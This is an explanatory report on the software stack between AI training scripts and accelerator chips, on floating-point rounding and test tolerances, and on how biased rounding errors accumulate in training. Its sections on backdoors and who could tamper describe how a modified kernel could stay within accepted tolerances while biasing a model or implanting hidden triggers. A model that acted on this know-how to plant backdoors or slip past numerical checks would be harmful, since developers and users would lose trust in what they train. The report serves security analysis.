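# Tampering with AI training through kernel libraries and machine learning compilers

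## What code runs between a training script and the chip, and who can read it?

Developers train an AI model by running a program, the training script, on accelerator chips, often thousands at once. The script is short and readable, and it describes the model's layers, names the training data and sets a few quantities, such as how fast the model should change. Almost all of the arithmetic happens in kernels, small programs that run on the chip and each perform one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. Many kernels come ready-made from kernel libraries such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS and cuDNN. Machine learning compilers, which turn a description of the model's computation into kernels, produce most of the others.

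Few people who train models read this code, and they cannot read a good part of it because the manufacturers ship that part only as machine code. Yet this code computes every weight in the finished model. Someone who altered a kernel to make its results slightly wrong in a chosen direction would not have to change the script or the data. Security researchers call this a supply-chain attack, because the attacker changes a component that the victim installs. Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues observe in *(A)iSpy* (2026) that developers audit their data and their finished models but trust the software that runs in between.

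### One training step

A language model consists of weights, billions of numbers arranged in matrices. Training text reaches it as tokens, whole numbers that stand for words or parts of words. In the forward pass, one kernel looks up a row of numbers for each token. Successive layers then multiply those rows by weights until the model produces a probability for every possible next token. Another kernel compares these probabilities with the actual next token and computes the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the prediction was.

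The backward pass computes the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change each weight to lower the loss. In a layer that computes Y = XW, X holds the inputs and W the weights. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to Y, the gradient for the weights is XᵀG, and the previous layer receives GWᵀ. Such a layer therefore needs three matrix multiplications per step, one forward and two backward. When many chips share the work, a communication library such as NVIDIA's NCCL adds up their gradients.

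The weight update comes last. In the simplest version, an optimizer kernel replaces W with W − η·XᵀG, where η is a small number called the learning rate. The next training step starts from the new weights, so any error in the gradient is now part of the model. A large run repeats this cycle many thousands of times.

Matrix multiplications take up most of the chip's cycles in a typical forward pass, according to PyTorch's *Generating State-of-the-Art GEMMs with TorchInductor's CuteDSL backend*. PyTorch is the open-source framework in which most researchers write their training scripts.

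### The route through cuBLAS

In PyTorch the forward multiplication is one line, `Y = X @ W`. Suppose X has 8,192 rows and 4,096 columns, and W is 4,096 by 4,096. Each entry of Y is then a sum of 4,096 products,

Y[i,j] = X[i,1]·W[1,j] + X[i,2]·W[2,j] + … + X[i,4096]·W[4096,j],

and Y has about 34 million entries. The line of PyTorch fixes the mathematics. It leaves open which part of the chip computes which entries, and in what order the chip adds the products. On an NVIDIA GPU, PyTorch normally passes cuBLAS the memory addresses of the matrices, their dimensions and their number format, and the library settles the rest.

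cuBLAS contains many kernels for the same multiplication. It picks one from the dimensions of the problem, by a cost model that NVIDIA keeps closed, as Yang, Deng and colleagues explain in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). Some of these kernels cut the long sum into pieces, compute the pieces in parallel and add them at the end; the manual, NVIDIA's *cuBLAS* (2026), leaves that choice to the library's heuristics unless the user makes it. The choice matters for the last digits of the result, because a chip rounds as it adds and a different order of addition rounds differently.

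Programmers have less control over which algorithm cuBLAS uses than the interface suggests. One common cuBLAS function has a parameter for choosing the algorithm, but NVIDIA says it has no effect on GPUs of the Ampere generation (2020) or later. A newer interface does let programmers choose, but PyTorch's ordinary multiplication does not expose that option. After cuBLAS chooses a kernel, the GPU driver loads the kernel's machine code from the library file onto the chip and starts it.

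### The route through torch.compile

PyTorch users can instead wrap the model in `torch.compile`, which records the model's operations as a graph and passes the graph to a compiler called TorchInductor. In the default mode, large matrix multiplications generally still go to the vendor's library, cuBLAS, and TorchInductor generates code for the smaller operations around them. Triton matrix multiplications belong to a mode called max-autotune, according to the PyTorch documentation that Pramodith B (2026) quotes.

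With max-autotune on, TorchInductor collects candidate kernels from each available source that can handle the shape and number format, times them on the actual GPU and keeps the fastest. It stores the result, which later runs reuse without repeating the timing. The candidates can come from cuBLAS, from NVIDIA's template collection CUTLASS, or from Triton, an open-source language and compiler for GPU kernels. PyTorch has also added an optional source, CuteDSL, for which TorchInductor queries a Python library that NVIDIA maintains, so NVIDIA can add new kernels without any change to PyTorch's own code.

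If a Triton kernel is chosen, it must still be compiled. Triton first divides the matrices into tiles and assigns each number to a thread, which begins to determine the order of addition. LLVM, a compiler toolkit, then lowers the result to PTX, NVIDIA's readable intermediate assembly language. Triton and LLVM are open source, but the final instructions come from ptxas, NVIDIA's closed-source assembler, which turns PTX into SASS, the machine code that the chip executes. ptxas does more than a typical assembler because it also allocates registers and schedules instructions, and Yang and colleagues warn that it may regroup an addition where it determines that the change is safe.

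Engineers who write kernels by hand in CUDA C++ reach closed-source code earlier in compilation. They use the NVCC compiler, and NVIDIA states in its documentation that the GPU part of the code goes through "proprietary NVIDIA compilers and assembler". For the recent Blackwell GPUs, NVCC and ptxas also accept an experimental control file that overrides their default behaviour for a particular workload. NVIDIA warns that such a file can cause incorrect execution. When one is used, an engineer can no longer predict the machine code from the source code and compiler version alone.

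### The route to a TPU

Google's TPU is an accelerator with its own software stack. Google's *TorchTPU* describes how PyTorch models run on it. `torch.compile` captures the graph as before, but XLA replaces TorchInductor. XLA is an open-source compiler that the frameworks JAX and TensorFlow also use. It merges operations and arranges the computation for the hardware, and a TPU-specific back end then produces the machine code. The framework calls the compiler and the runtime through PJRT, an interface that Google has released as open source. On a TPU, a file called `libtpu.so` implements that interface, and users receive it already compiled.

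### What the layers decide and what they can read

On either GPU route, the script specifies the mathematical operations, and the lower layers determine how they are carried out. The library or TorchInductor selects the kernel. The kernel's author, or Triton, determines how to split the work and most of the order in which numbers are added. The assembler can still adjust details of the procedure.

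A kernel receives arrays of numbers and their shapes. Nothing in a call to cuBLAS shows whether the numbers came from a poem or a contract, or which layer of the model they belong to. But two kernels receive token numbers, which anyone with the model's vocabulary can translate back into words. One looks up the embedding rows for the tokens, and the other computes the loss.

The cuBLAS library as a whole can access more than any single kernel, because part of it is ordinary CPU code that runs inside the training process, with that process's permissions, and stays loaded between calls. On the GPU, the driver and the hardware keep each process out of the memory of others, as Lin, Yan and colleagues describe in *GPUBreach* (2026). This isolation doesn't protect a training run from a library it has loaded, since the weights and gradients are in the same process. The part of the driver that runs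 in the operating system's kernel has even more power, because it controls the GPU's memory for every process. A small processor on the chip, which runs its own firmware, also helps manage the device.

Lin and colleagues also cut the accuracy of models in use from as much as 80% to zero by changing a single branch of cuBLAS's machine code in GPU memory. Any user would notice such a drop, but a change that affects training without being noticed is much harder to build.

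### Which parts are open

"Open" here means that outsiders can read the source code. An expert can also disassemble a binary, but this is slow for files as large as NVIDIA's Linux packages for cuBLAS, which take up about 400 to 500 megabytes and don't include source code.

| Component | What it does | Open | Binary only | Who builds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cuDNN | Kernels for attention, convolution and related operations | The front end and a growing set of kernels | The core library | NVIDIA |
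| cuBLAS | Matrix multiplication | Header files and documentation | The library, including its choice of kernel | NVIDIA |
| NVCC | Compiles CUDA C++ | Documentation | The GPU compiler | NVIDIA |
| ptxas | Turns PTX into SASS | The PTX language has a public specification | The assembler | NVIDIA |
| NVIDIA GPU driver | Manages the GPU, loads kernels, compiles PTX at load time | The kernel modules | The user-space libraries and the firmware | NVIDIA |
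| XLA | Compiles whole models | The shared compiler and the GPU and CPU back ends | The TPU back end (as of 2024) | Google and partners in the OpenXLA project |
| TPU runtime | Runs compiled programs on a TPU | The PJRT interface | `libtpu.so` | Google |
| Triton | Kernel language and compiler | All of it, down to PTX | Nothing of its own, but it relies on ptxas on NVIDIA GPUs | Philippe Tillet began it as doctoral research at Harvard and developed it further at OpenAI; Meta, AMD, NVIDIA and others contribute |
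| AMD's ROCm libraries (rocBLAS, MIOpen and others) | The counterparts of cuBLAS and cuDNN | The source of the main libraries | The GPU's firmware, below the libraries | AMD, with outside contributors |

Several of these entries have changed in recent years, mostly towards openness. NVIDIA releases cuDNN Frontend under the permissive MIT licence, and it now includes the source of kernels for the forward pass, backward pass and weight gradient. It still requires the cuDNN library itself, which NVIDIA publishes as a binary of roughly 500 megabytes.

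NVIDIA's driver is only partly open source. Armstrong (2024) announced the move to open source in *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules*, but it covers only the parts that run inside the Linux kernel (a different sense of the word "kernel"). Blackwell and later GPUs now work only with these open modules. NVIDIA states in its notes for driver 595.84 that the user-space components are identical whichever modules a customer installs. Those components remain proprietary and include the compiler that turns PTX into machine code, so the open part of the driver is less relevant to tampering with arithmetic.

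The evidence for the TPU entry is older. In 2024, a user who posted *How to build for TPU* in the XLA project's public forum learned that the TPU back end was not open source. Developers can inspect the compiler's output with XProf, a profiling tool from Google, which also makes the compiler. Google says XProf can display the machine instructions that a TPU core receives in each clock cycle.

The literature on AMD is inconsistent. Yang and colleagues group rocBLAS with cuBLAS as a closed library, although AMD has published rocBLAS's source code for years. AMD's compiler also builds on LLVM, so the last compilation step doesn't use a closed assembler like NVIDIA's ptxas.

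Even when the source code is public, most teams install a package that someone else built. Reading the source then helps only if they can verify that the package was built from that code.

### Code that the driver assembles at load time

A program for NVIDIA GPUs can contain machine code, PTX, or both. Machine code works only on closely related chips. For example, according to NVIDIA's *The CUDA platform*, code built for version 8.6 GPUs runs on version 8.9 but will not load on 9.0. If the program contains no machine code that fits the chip, the driver compiles the PTX when the program loads. This is how cuBLAS can run on GPUs that did not exist when NVIDIA built it.

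The driver caches the machine code it compiles from PTX and discards that cache after an upgrade. The new driver then recompiles the same PTX with a newer compiler, which may arrange the additions differently. A team can therefore run an unchanged program on unchanged data and get different last digits because an administrator updated the driver. A checksum of the program's files would not detect the update, because administrators install the driver separately on the host machine. In a rented data centre, those administrators often work for the cloud company.

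Programs that carry finished code for the right chip avoid this, as do Triton kernels that ptxas has already assembled, but a new library version may still change their results. NVIDIA promises bit-identical results from cuBLAS only within one version of its toolkit, on the same type of GPU and under certain settings. Engineers therefore expect small unexplained differences after an update, which could help someone hide a deliberate one.

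### Backdoors, and who could tamper

A deliberate change could either bias the model in general, for instance by making it slightly worse at some class of task, or implant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a chosen trigger is present. A programming assistant with a backdoor might normally write sound code but leave a security hole when the request contains a certain phrase. Ordinary testing would miss the backdoor unless a tester happened to use that phrase.

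*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* deals with a related danger, models that covertly serve the interests of a particular person or state. It reports that researchers can already train such loyalties into models with public weights, in forms that audits based only on the model's answers fail to detect. It is far less clear whether anyone could do this by tampering with kernels. A kernel processes numbers without information about what they represent, and engineers compare its output with that of other kernels. But they accept small differences. It is an open question whether a modified library or compiler could bias what a model learns, or implant a backdoor, while keeping its errors within that tolerance, and if so, which checks would catch it.

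Vendor employees have the best opportunity to tamper. An engineer at NVIDIA or Google who writes kernels or maintains an assembler can alter code that outsiders do not review, and a single release reaches most of the industry. This wide distribution is also a handicap, because the same binary runs on thousands of unrelated workloads, any of which might expose the change, and the engineer does not know the details of the model that a particular customer will train next year.

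A state that can compel a vendor has the same access without recruiting anyone in secret. It might also demand a special version for one customer, which would keep the tampered code away from other customers who might notice it. The targeted customer could discover the tampering by comparing its files with another customer's copy of the same release.

Insiders at the laboratory may be better placed to tamper with training than either. They know the model's dimensions, vocabulary and data, all of which a vendor's engineer would have to guess. Those with access to the builds can replace a library in the software image that every machine loads, or change a kernel that only their employer uses. Such private kernels are not rare. Yang and colleagues report, for example, that the Chinese company DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with its own matrix multiplication library for its V4 model. A laboratory that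 does this depends less on NVIDIA's library and more on the few employees who can read the replacement.

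## How much numerical error do engineers accept, and why?

Two correct matrix multiplication kernels usually disagree in the last digits because they round at different points. When a laboratory switches libraries, its engineers therefore accept a new kernel if its results are close enough to those of a kernel they trust. The difference they allow depends on the number format and partly on habit.

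### Floating-point numbers and their formats

A chip stores most of a model's numbers in floating point, which is scientific notation in base two. Each number has a sign, a fixed count of significant digits and an exponent that sets how far to shift the point. Because the format has few digits, the chip rounds nearly every exact result to a nearby number the format can represent, and the difference is the rounding error. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1.00012, which the 32-bit format fp32 stores with an error of about 0.00000004 and the 16-bit format bf16 stores as 1.

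*Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) lists the formats that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs support. The gaps in the third column follow from the number of digits.

| Format | Significant binary digits | Gap between neighbours just above 1 | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 24 | 0.00000012 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| fp16 | 11 | 0.00098 | 65,504 |
| bf16 | 8 | 0.0078 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
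| fp8 (E4M3) | 4 | 0.125 | 448 |
| fp8 (E5M2) | 3 | 0.25 | 57,344 |
| fp4 (E2M1) | 2 | 0.5 | 6 |

bf16 has the range of fp32 with a third of its digits. fp16 is finer, but large numbers overflow it. When Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran Google's Gemma-3-4B model in fp16, some intermediate values exceeded the range and every prediction came out as "not a number". The 4-bit format contains only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives, so kernels that use it also store a scale factor for each small block of numbers.

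Engineers give up numerical precision to save memory and time. Yuan and colleagues say that running a language model in fp32 takes twice as much memory and time as running it in bf16. A training run usually mixes formats, with the large multiplications in bf16 or fp8 and the running totals in a format close to fp32.

### Why the order of addition matters

Between 256 and 512, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 2 apart, so the format cannot represent 257. That number lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule rounds a tie to the neighbour whose last stored binary digit is 0, which here is 256. The result of adding 1 to 256 twice therefore depends on the order. In the order (256 + 1) + 1, each addition gives 256, as would any further additions of 1. In the order 256 + (1 + 1), the chip first computes 2 and then 258, the correct answer.

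Ordinary addition is associative, meaning that how the numbers are grouped doesn't affect the sum. Floating-point addition isn't associative in any of these formats. In fp32, 16,777,216 is the first whole number that stays the same when 1 is added to it. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* takes eight numbers that add up to exactly zero, shuffles them 10,000 times, and adds them in 64-bit arithmetic, which gives 102 different sums, all very close to zero.

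### Why two correct kernels disagree

Each entry of the matrix product Y = XW from the earlier example is a sum of 4,096 products. Yang and colleagues rank the reduction order, meaning the order in which a sum's terms are added, above every other cause of differing bits. A GPU typically builds a long sum in stages. Each thread adds the numbers it holds, neighbouring threads combine their subtotals, and groups of threads combine theirs. If a programmer changes the number of threads, the order of addition changes too. Programmers choose such settings for speed, so a search for the fastest kernel, such as TorchInductor's, may also determine the last digits of the result.

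The shape of the matrices has the same effect, because libraries choose a kernel by shape. Thinking Machines multiplied one row of numbers by a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, then multiplied the same row again as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The row's results changed by as much as 1,669, although they should not depend on the other rows. This is an extreme case, since individual products reached a million and the positive and negative ones nearly cancelled. Running the script again gave the same difference, so it was not random.

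Another difference comes from the fused multiply-add, a single instruction that computes a × b + c and rounds once. A chip can instead multiply, round, add and round again. For 17 × 17 − 288 in bf16, the exact product, 289, falls between two bf16 numbers and rounds to 288, so the separate instructions give 0, while the fused one gives 1. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that compilers choose between the two forms when they have the opportunity, and choose differently on different hardware. Compilers also simplify formulas. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the open-source compiler TVM turned (0.1x + 0.3 − 0.1)/√1.0 into 0.1x + 0.2. The two formulas are mathematically equal, but the chip rounds fewer times when it computes the second.

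NVIDIA GPUs do most matrix multiplications in circuits called tensor cores, which don't follow the usual standard for floating-point rounding. Full compliance would need extra circuitry for every addition, and AI workloads tend to tolerate the error. A tensor core aligns a group of products with the largest one, cuts off the digits beyond a fixed number of binary places, and adds. For bf16 inputs, Khattak and Mikaitis found groups of 8 products with 24 binary places on the A100, and groups of 16 with 25 places on the newer H100. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives the same two widths. Both chips also truncate the final fp32 result instead of rounding it to the nearest number. Truncation always moves a number towards zero, so even hardware that nobody has tampered with has a slight bias in its errors.

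The differences are larger in fp8. The H100's native fp8 instruction keeps only 13 binary places, so if the largest product in a group is 1, it drops any part of the other products below 1/8,192. The B200 keeps 25 places and drops only what is below about 1/33,000,000. The H100 can also multiply fp8 numbers through a different instruction, which first converts them to fp16 and keeps more digits, so two fp8 kernels can give different results on the same chip. NVIDIA documents little of this. According to *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026), NVIDIA's manual describes the H100's precision for these sums as somewhere between half and single, and gives no figure for the matching instructions on the B200 and B300.

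Each of these kernels will still normally give the same result when rerun on the same machine. Atomic additions can make the result vary between runs, because they let many cores add to one place in memory in whatever order the cores finish. Thinking Machines reports that a language model's forward pass typically doesn't use them, but that FlashAttention, a widely used method for computing attention, commonly does in the backward pass. Two identical training runs can therefore produce different results. Yang and colleagues report that DeepSeek removed this source of variation from its V4 model by giving each of the GPU's processors a separate buffer and adding up the buffers in a fixed order.

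### What a test accepts

With so many harmless causes of disagreement, a test that demanded identical bits would reject most correct kernels. PyTorch's *torch.testing* documents the usual alternative, a function called `assert_close`. It accepts a result if

|actual − expected| ≤ atol + rtol × |expected|.

Here rtol is a relative tolerance, a fraction of the expected value, and atol is an absolute one, which matters mainly when the expected value is close to zero. Engineers can set both, but PyTorch supplies defaults. drisspg (2025) compared the relative tolerances with the largest relative error that a single correct rounding can cause:

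| Format | Default rtol | Default atol | rtol as a multiple of one rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 0.0000013 | 0.00001 | 21.8 |
| fp16 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 2.0 |
| bf16 | 0.016 | 0.00001 | 4.1 |

The multiples follow no obvious rule. drisspg looked for a derivation of the exact values and found no good explanation but "vibes". PyTorch's default tolerances don't cover fp8 or 4-bit formats, and it requires exact equality for unlisted types, so anyone who compares fp8 outputs directly has to pick a tolerance.

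The error from one rounding is also a poor standard for a matrix multiplication, which may round hundreds or thousands of times per entry. A correct kernel can therefore fail the default test, particularly where large terms cancel and leave a small result. The engineer must then find out whether the kernel has a bug or the limit is too strict, but raising the limit is less work. Thinking Machines mentions "bumping up the atol/rtol on the failing unit test" among the temptations engineers should resist.

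A new kernel usually has to pass two checks. Engineers first compare its outputs on random inputs with those of a reference, which may be an existing kernel or a slower version in higher precision. PyTorch's helper function for generating such inputs draws floating-point numbers uniformly between −9 and 9 by default. If the outputs are close enough, the engineers train a model with the new kernel for a while and compare its loss curve, the loss plotted against training steps, with the curve from the old kernel.

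The second check is largely informal. The two curves will not match exactly, so someone looks for a gap or a spike and judges whether it matters. Each point on the curve averages the loss over many thousands of tokens, so an error that affects only a few of them hardly moves it. The random inputs have a different weakness, which is that they look nothing like a real model's activations and gradients.

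### How large ordinary differences are

Chen and colleagues measured how compilation changes the outputs of small image classifiers. They compiled three models with three compilers (`torch.compile`, TVM and ONNX Runtime), on a CPU and on a GPU, and ran 100 test images through the original and compiled versions in each of the 18 settings. No prediction changed, although a test of 100 images per setting would easily miss a rare change. The outputs always differed, and Chen and colleagues put the largest difference at about one part in a million. That figure may be too low. Their table gives logarithms without naming the base. If the base is 10, the smallest deviations are near 10⁻¹¹, which would be surprising in fp32, whose numbers near 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart. If the logarithms are natural, the largest deviation is about 0.002.

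Language models are more sensitive to numerical error, because they write one token at a time and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU (A100 and L40S), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. The models always took the most probable token, so in exact arithmetic the answers would have been identical. One reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, gave answers that diverged somewhere on 99.6% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark in bf16, compared with 5.8% in fp32.

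In one pair of diverging answers, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in the first set-up. In the second, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% against 46.64% for "know", and the rest of the answer was different. Most shifts are smaller. On the same benchmark, the standard deviation of the leading token's probability across set-ups was about 0.39 percentage points on the A100 and 0.36 on the L40S, and roughly a seventh as large in fp16.

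The most quoted number from this work is a 9-point standard deviation in the same model's accuracy on AIME'24, a mathematics competition. The test has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. On the larger benchmark, accuracy varied by about one point, even though the text of nearly every response changed at some point.

Khatri isolated the effect of batch size by keeping the GPU fixed for each comparison. In bf16, changing the batch size among 4, 8 and 16 changed the activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers, by about 1%. The first generated token changed for 2.1% of prompts, and by the twentieth token a quarter of the pairs of outputs had diverged. In fp32, none of the 5,610 prompts per model diverged within 20 tokens, though Yuan and colleagues studied much longer reasoning chains. The activations did not drift steadily as the batch grew, and the rounding errors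 at each batch size behaved like a new random sample.

The same variation appears in ordinary use. Thinking Machines sent the same question 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, again always taking the most probable token, and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". With kernels that kept the same reduction order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. Changing the software that runs the model has a similar effect. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared five software packages with a reference and found that answers diverged as early as the twelfth token. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), switching between bf16 and fp16 changed the output for 64 to 70% of programming prompts.

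### What the tolerance leaves open

An attacker could exploit the tolerance that engineers allow for rounding. If the reference value for one bf16 entry is 258, PyTorch's default test accepts 254, 255, 256, 258, 260 and 262. For an entry of ordinary size, the test accepts between five and nine bf16 values. An attacker who controlled the kernel could therefore choose among at least five values for almost every one of the about 34 million entries in the matrix Y and still pass. Limits calibrated to measured rounding error would narrow the choice but not remove it. The test measures only the distance from the reference, so it cannot distinguish a 256 caused by rounding from a 256 chosen by the attacker.

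## Can errors of that size change what a model learns?

A single rounding error is tiny, but rounding errors occur at every training step and accumulate in the weights. Over a long run, the direction of these errors matters more than their size, because random errors mostly cancel while errors biased in one direction add up.

### How a small bias overtakes a larger random error

Suppose that each step adds an error to one of the model's weights. The errors have mean b, which is the bias, and standard deviation s, which is their spread. After T steps the bias has moved the weight by Tb. If the errors at different steps are independent, their variances add up to Ts², so the random part has a typical size of s√T. The bias is larger when

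Tb > s√T, which means T > (s/b)².

A bias one hundredth the size of the spread therefore exceeds the random part after 10,000 steps, and a bias one thousandth the size does so after 1,000,000. The table gives the sizes in units of s.

| Steps | Random part | Bias, if b = s/100 | Bias, if b = s/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 1,000 | 100 |
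| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Real runs fall between these two cases. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) took 100,000 steps as a realistic schedule for training a language model from scratch. In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, Qiu and Yao (2025) trained a small model for 600,000 steps. Over 100,000 steps, a bias of s/100 grows to about three times the random part, while a bias of s/1000 grows to about a third of it.

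Small biases in many weights can also combine. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million weights. If each weight has a bias of s/1000, in a pattern of positive and negative signs that stays the same from step to step, the biases from a single step add up to 4,096 × s/1000, or about 4s, along that pattern. Independent random errors contribute only about s in the same direction. A coordinated bias that takes a million steps to stand out in any one weight can therefore exceed the random error along the pattern after one step.

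### What the calculation leaves out

Training usually keeps the sum Tb from growing without limit, because the gradient moves a weight back toward its best value. Suppose a weight w has a best value of 0 and the loss near that value is ½hw², where h measures how steeply the loss curves. With learning rate η and an error e whose mean is b, each step replaces w with w − η(hw + e). On average the weight stops moving when hw + b = 0, or w = −b/h, so the bias shifts the weight by a fixed amount that further steps do not increase.

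This shift is very small if the loss curves steeply, but if the loss is nearly flat, h is close to zero and the weight can drift for the whole run. Biased errors can therefore cause the largest changes in aspects of a model that hardly affect its training loss. A backdoor would be one of them, because a behaviour whose trigger never appears in the training data has almost no effect on the loss.

The effect of an error also depends on the optimizer. Most language models train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which divides each weight's recent average gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients. A kernel that made every gradient 1% too large would have almost no effect, because the extra 1% cancels in the division. But if a weight's true gradient is close to zero, the division magnifies the error. If the kernel adds an average error b to gradients of typical size s, the weight moves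 by about η·b/s per step on average, where η is the learning rate, even if b and s are both very small. With a learning rate of 0.001 and b = s/100, the weight moves about 0.00001 per step, or 0.1 over 10,000 steps.

Each step also adds randomness by using a different sample of text, and the gradient varies with the sample, usually by far more than the rounding error. This makes a biased error harder to see when comparing two runs on different data, but it doesn't remove the bias.

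### A rounding bias that destroyed training runs

For more than two years, users of nanoGPT, a small open-source training program, reported that GPT-2 models trained in bf16 with FlashAttention could learn normally for thousands of steps before the loss suddenly exploded. Using standard attention or fp32 avoided the problem but slowed training. Nobody had explained the failure until Qiu and Yao traced it to rounding errors, although each individual rounding was correct.

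Qiu and Yao reproduced the training failure with a GPT-2 model of 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, on four A100 GPUs. Each step used 524,288 tokens of web text, and the learning rate rose to 0.001 over the first 2,000 steps. They recorded the batches from a failed run and reused them in the same order, so that differences in the data could not explain differences between runs.

A language model uses attention to combine information from different tokens. Three weight matrices turn each token's row of numbers into a query, a key and a value. The kernel compares a token's query with the keys of that token and the earlier ones to give each of them a score. It subtracts the highest score from all the scores, to keep the numbers in range, and takes exponentials. Each token now has a factor between 0 and 1, with exactly 1 for the token that scored highest. The kernel multiplies each value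 by its factor, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the factors.

The problem starts when two tokens tie for the highest score. Both have a factor of 1, so the kernel adds their values unchanged. A bf16 number has 8 significant binary digits, and the sum of two such numbers can need a ninth. If the ninth digit is 1, the sum lies halfway between two bf16 numbers, and the usual rule for halfway cases would round it up about as often as down.

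But the sum also contains small contributions from other tokens, because the kernel adds in fp32 before it rounds to bf16. In the part of the output that Qiu and Yao examined, most of the values were negative, so the small contributions tended to push the sum just past the halfway point, and the kernel rounded to the more negative neighbour. If the ninth digit is 0, rounding only drops the small contributions. That error is in the opposite direction, but it is much too small to cancel the first.

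In one of their examples, the sum is −4.70399. This is just past −4.703125, the halfway point between the neighbouring bf16 numbers −4.6875 and −4.71875, so the kernel stores −4.71875, an error of −0.0148. PyTorch's default test for bf16 would allow an error about five times as large. No test of this number alone could show a fault, because −4.71875 is the closest value bf16 can represent.

### From the rounding error to the exploding loss

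The backward pass reuses the attention output to compute a number δ for each token. It multiplies each entry of the output by the matching entry of the output's gradient and adds up the products. In the affected entries the gradient was negative as well, so an output that was too negative made δ too large. If ε[t] is the error in δ for token t, the accurate gradient for the query matrix differs from the bf16 gradient by

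α · Σₜ ε[t] · k̄[t]ᵀx[t],

where α is a constant, x[t] is the token's input to the layer, and k̄[t] is the average of the keys, weighted by attention. Each product k̄[t]ᵀx[t] is a matrix of rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row.

Qiu and Yao found that these matrices closely resembled each other, both between tokens far apart in the text and between steps. If the matrices had little in common, the errors from different tokens would mostly cancel even with a positive ε. Because they are similar, the total error is roughly a single matrix R times the sum of the ε[t]. Qiu and Yao tracked that sum from step 6,580 to step 6,680, shortly before the failure, and found it consistently positive. The accumulated error is the term Tb from the calculation above, and R is the direction in which it grows.

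As the error built up, so did the spectral norm of the query matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a list of numbers. The larger norm produced larger activations, and eventually the loss exploded. Weight decay, which many training runs use to pull weights back towards zero, was turned off here.

Several substitutions support this account. Using FlashAttention only in the second layer caused the failure, and using standard attention only in that layer prevented it. Using fp32 for the outputs of six of the layer's 12 heads also prevented it. The strongest evidence is that the run also stayed stable when the kernel used fp32 only for the product of factors and values.

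The repair changes a few lines of the kernel. When a row of scores has a repeated positive maximum, the kernel subtracts a multiple of that maximum, such as twice its value. When the repeated maximum is negative, it subtracts nothing. Every factor is then less than 1. In exact arithmetic, the repair doesn't change the result, because the final division cancels whatever the kernel subtracted. In bf16, the original kernel ruined the GPT-2 training run, but the repaired kernel kept the same model stable for 600,000 steps with either AdamW or another optimizer, Muon, and kept a larger GPT-2 model stable for 100,000 steps.

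Qiu and Yao studied one failure in a small model and don't claim that larger models will fail in the same way. They did find repeated maxima and similar error matrices in Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, and they report consistent findings on an NVIDIA gaming GPU and a Huawei accelerator.

### Wrong gradients in a run that looks healthy

An exploding loss alerts engineers, but *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious failure in FlashAttention-3, a later version for NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs such as the H100. The paper reports training a model of 450 million parameters on 50 billion tokens. Nothing looked wrong for the first 25 billion tokens, so engineers who compared loss curves for only the first third of the run would have approved the kernel. The gradient then grew a thousandfold, although no value overflowed. The run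 ended with a loss 0.2 higher than the same model reached with fp32 attention, which means it gave the correct next token a probability about 18% lower on average.

Part of the cause was a fused multiply-add, an instruction that multiplies and adds with one rounding instead of two. The kernel used it to scale the scores and subtract the maximum in one operation, so the highest score no longer came out as exactly zero. When Chen, Dong and colleagues separated the two operations, the run stayed stable to the end, with a loss only 0.01 to 0.02 above that of fp32 attention. Yet on data from the most affected layers of the original run, the repaired kernel's query gradients still had a median error of 219% of the correct gradient's size.

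The remaining error comes from rounding the score gradients. In the backward pass, the kernel computes a gradient for each score, and the gradients for any one query sum to exactly zero. The kernel rounds them to bf16 before it multiplies them by the keys, and the rounded gradients no longer sum to zero. Chen, Dong and colleagues illustrate this with four score gradients: 1 + 3/1024, −1, −3/1024 and 0. The first rounds to 1 in bf16, so the sum becomes −3/1024. If all four keys have 65,536 as their first entry and the scaling constant is 1/8, the kernel returns −24 for a number that should be 0.

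The keys in this example are deliberately extreme, but keys did grow in the failing run. Two-thirds of the way through, a typical key entry in one of the affected layers was about 240, compared with 3 under fp32 attention. The rounding error drove this growth, because wrong gradients made the queries and keys larger, and larger keys made the gradients more wrong. At the same point, typical attention scores in the worst layers were above 39,000 with the repaired kernel and below 10 with fp32 attention, even though the two models had almost the same loss.

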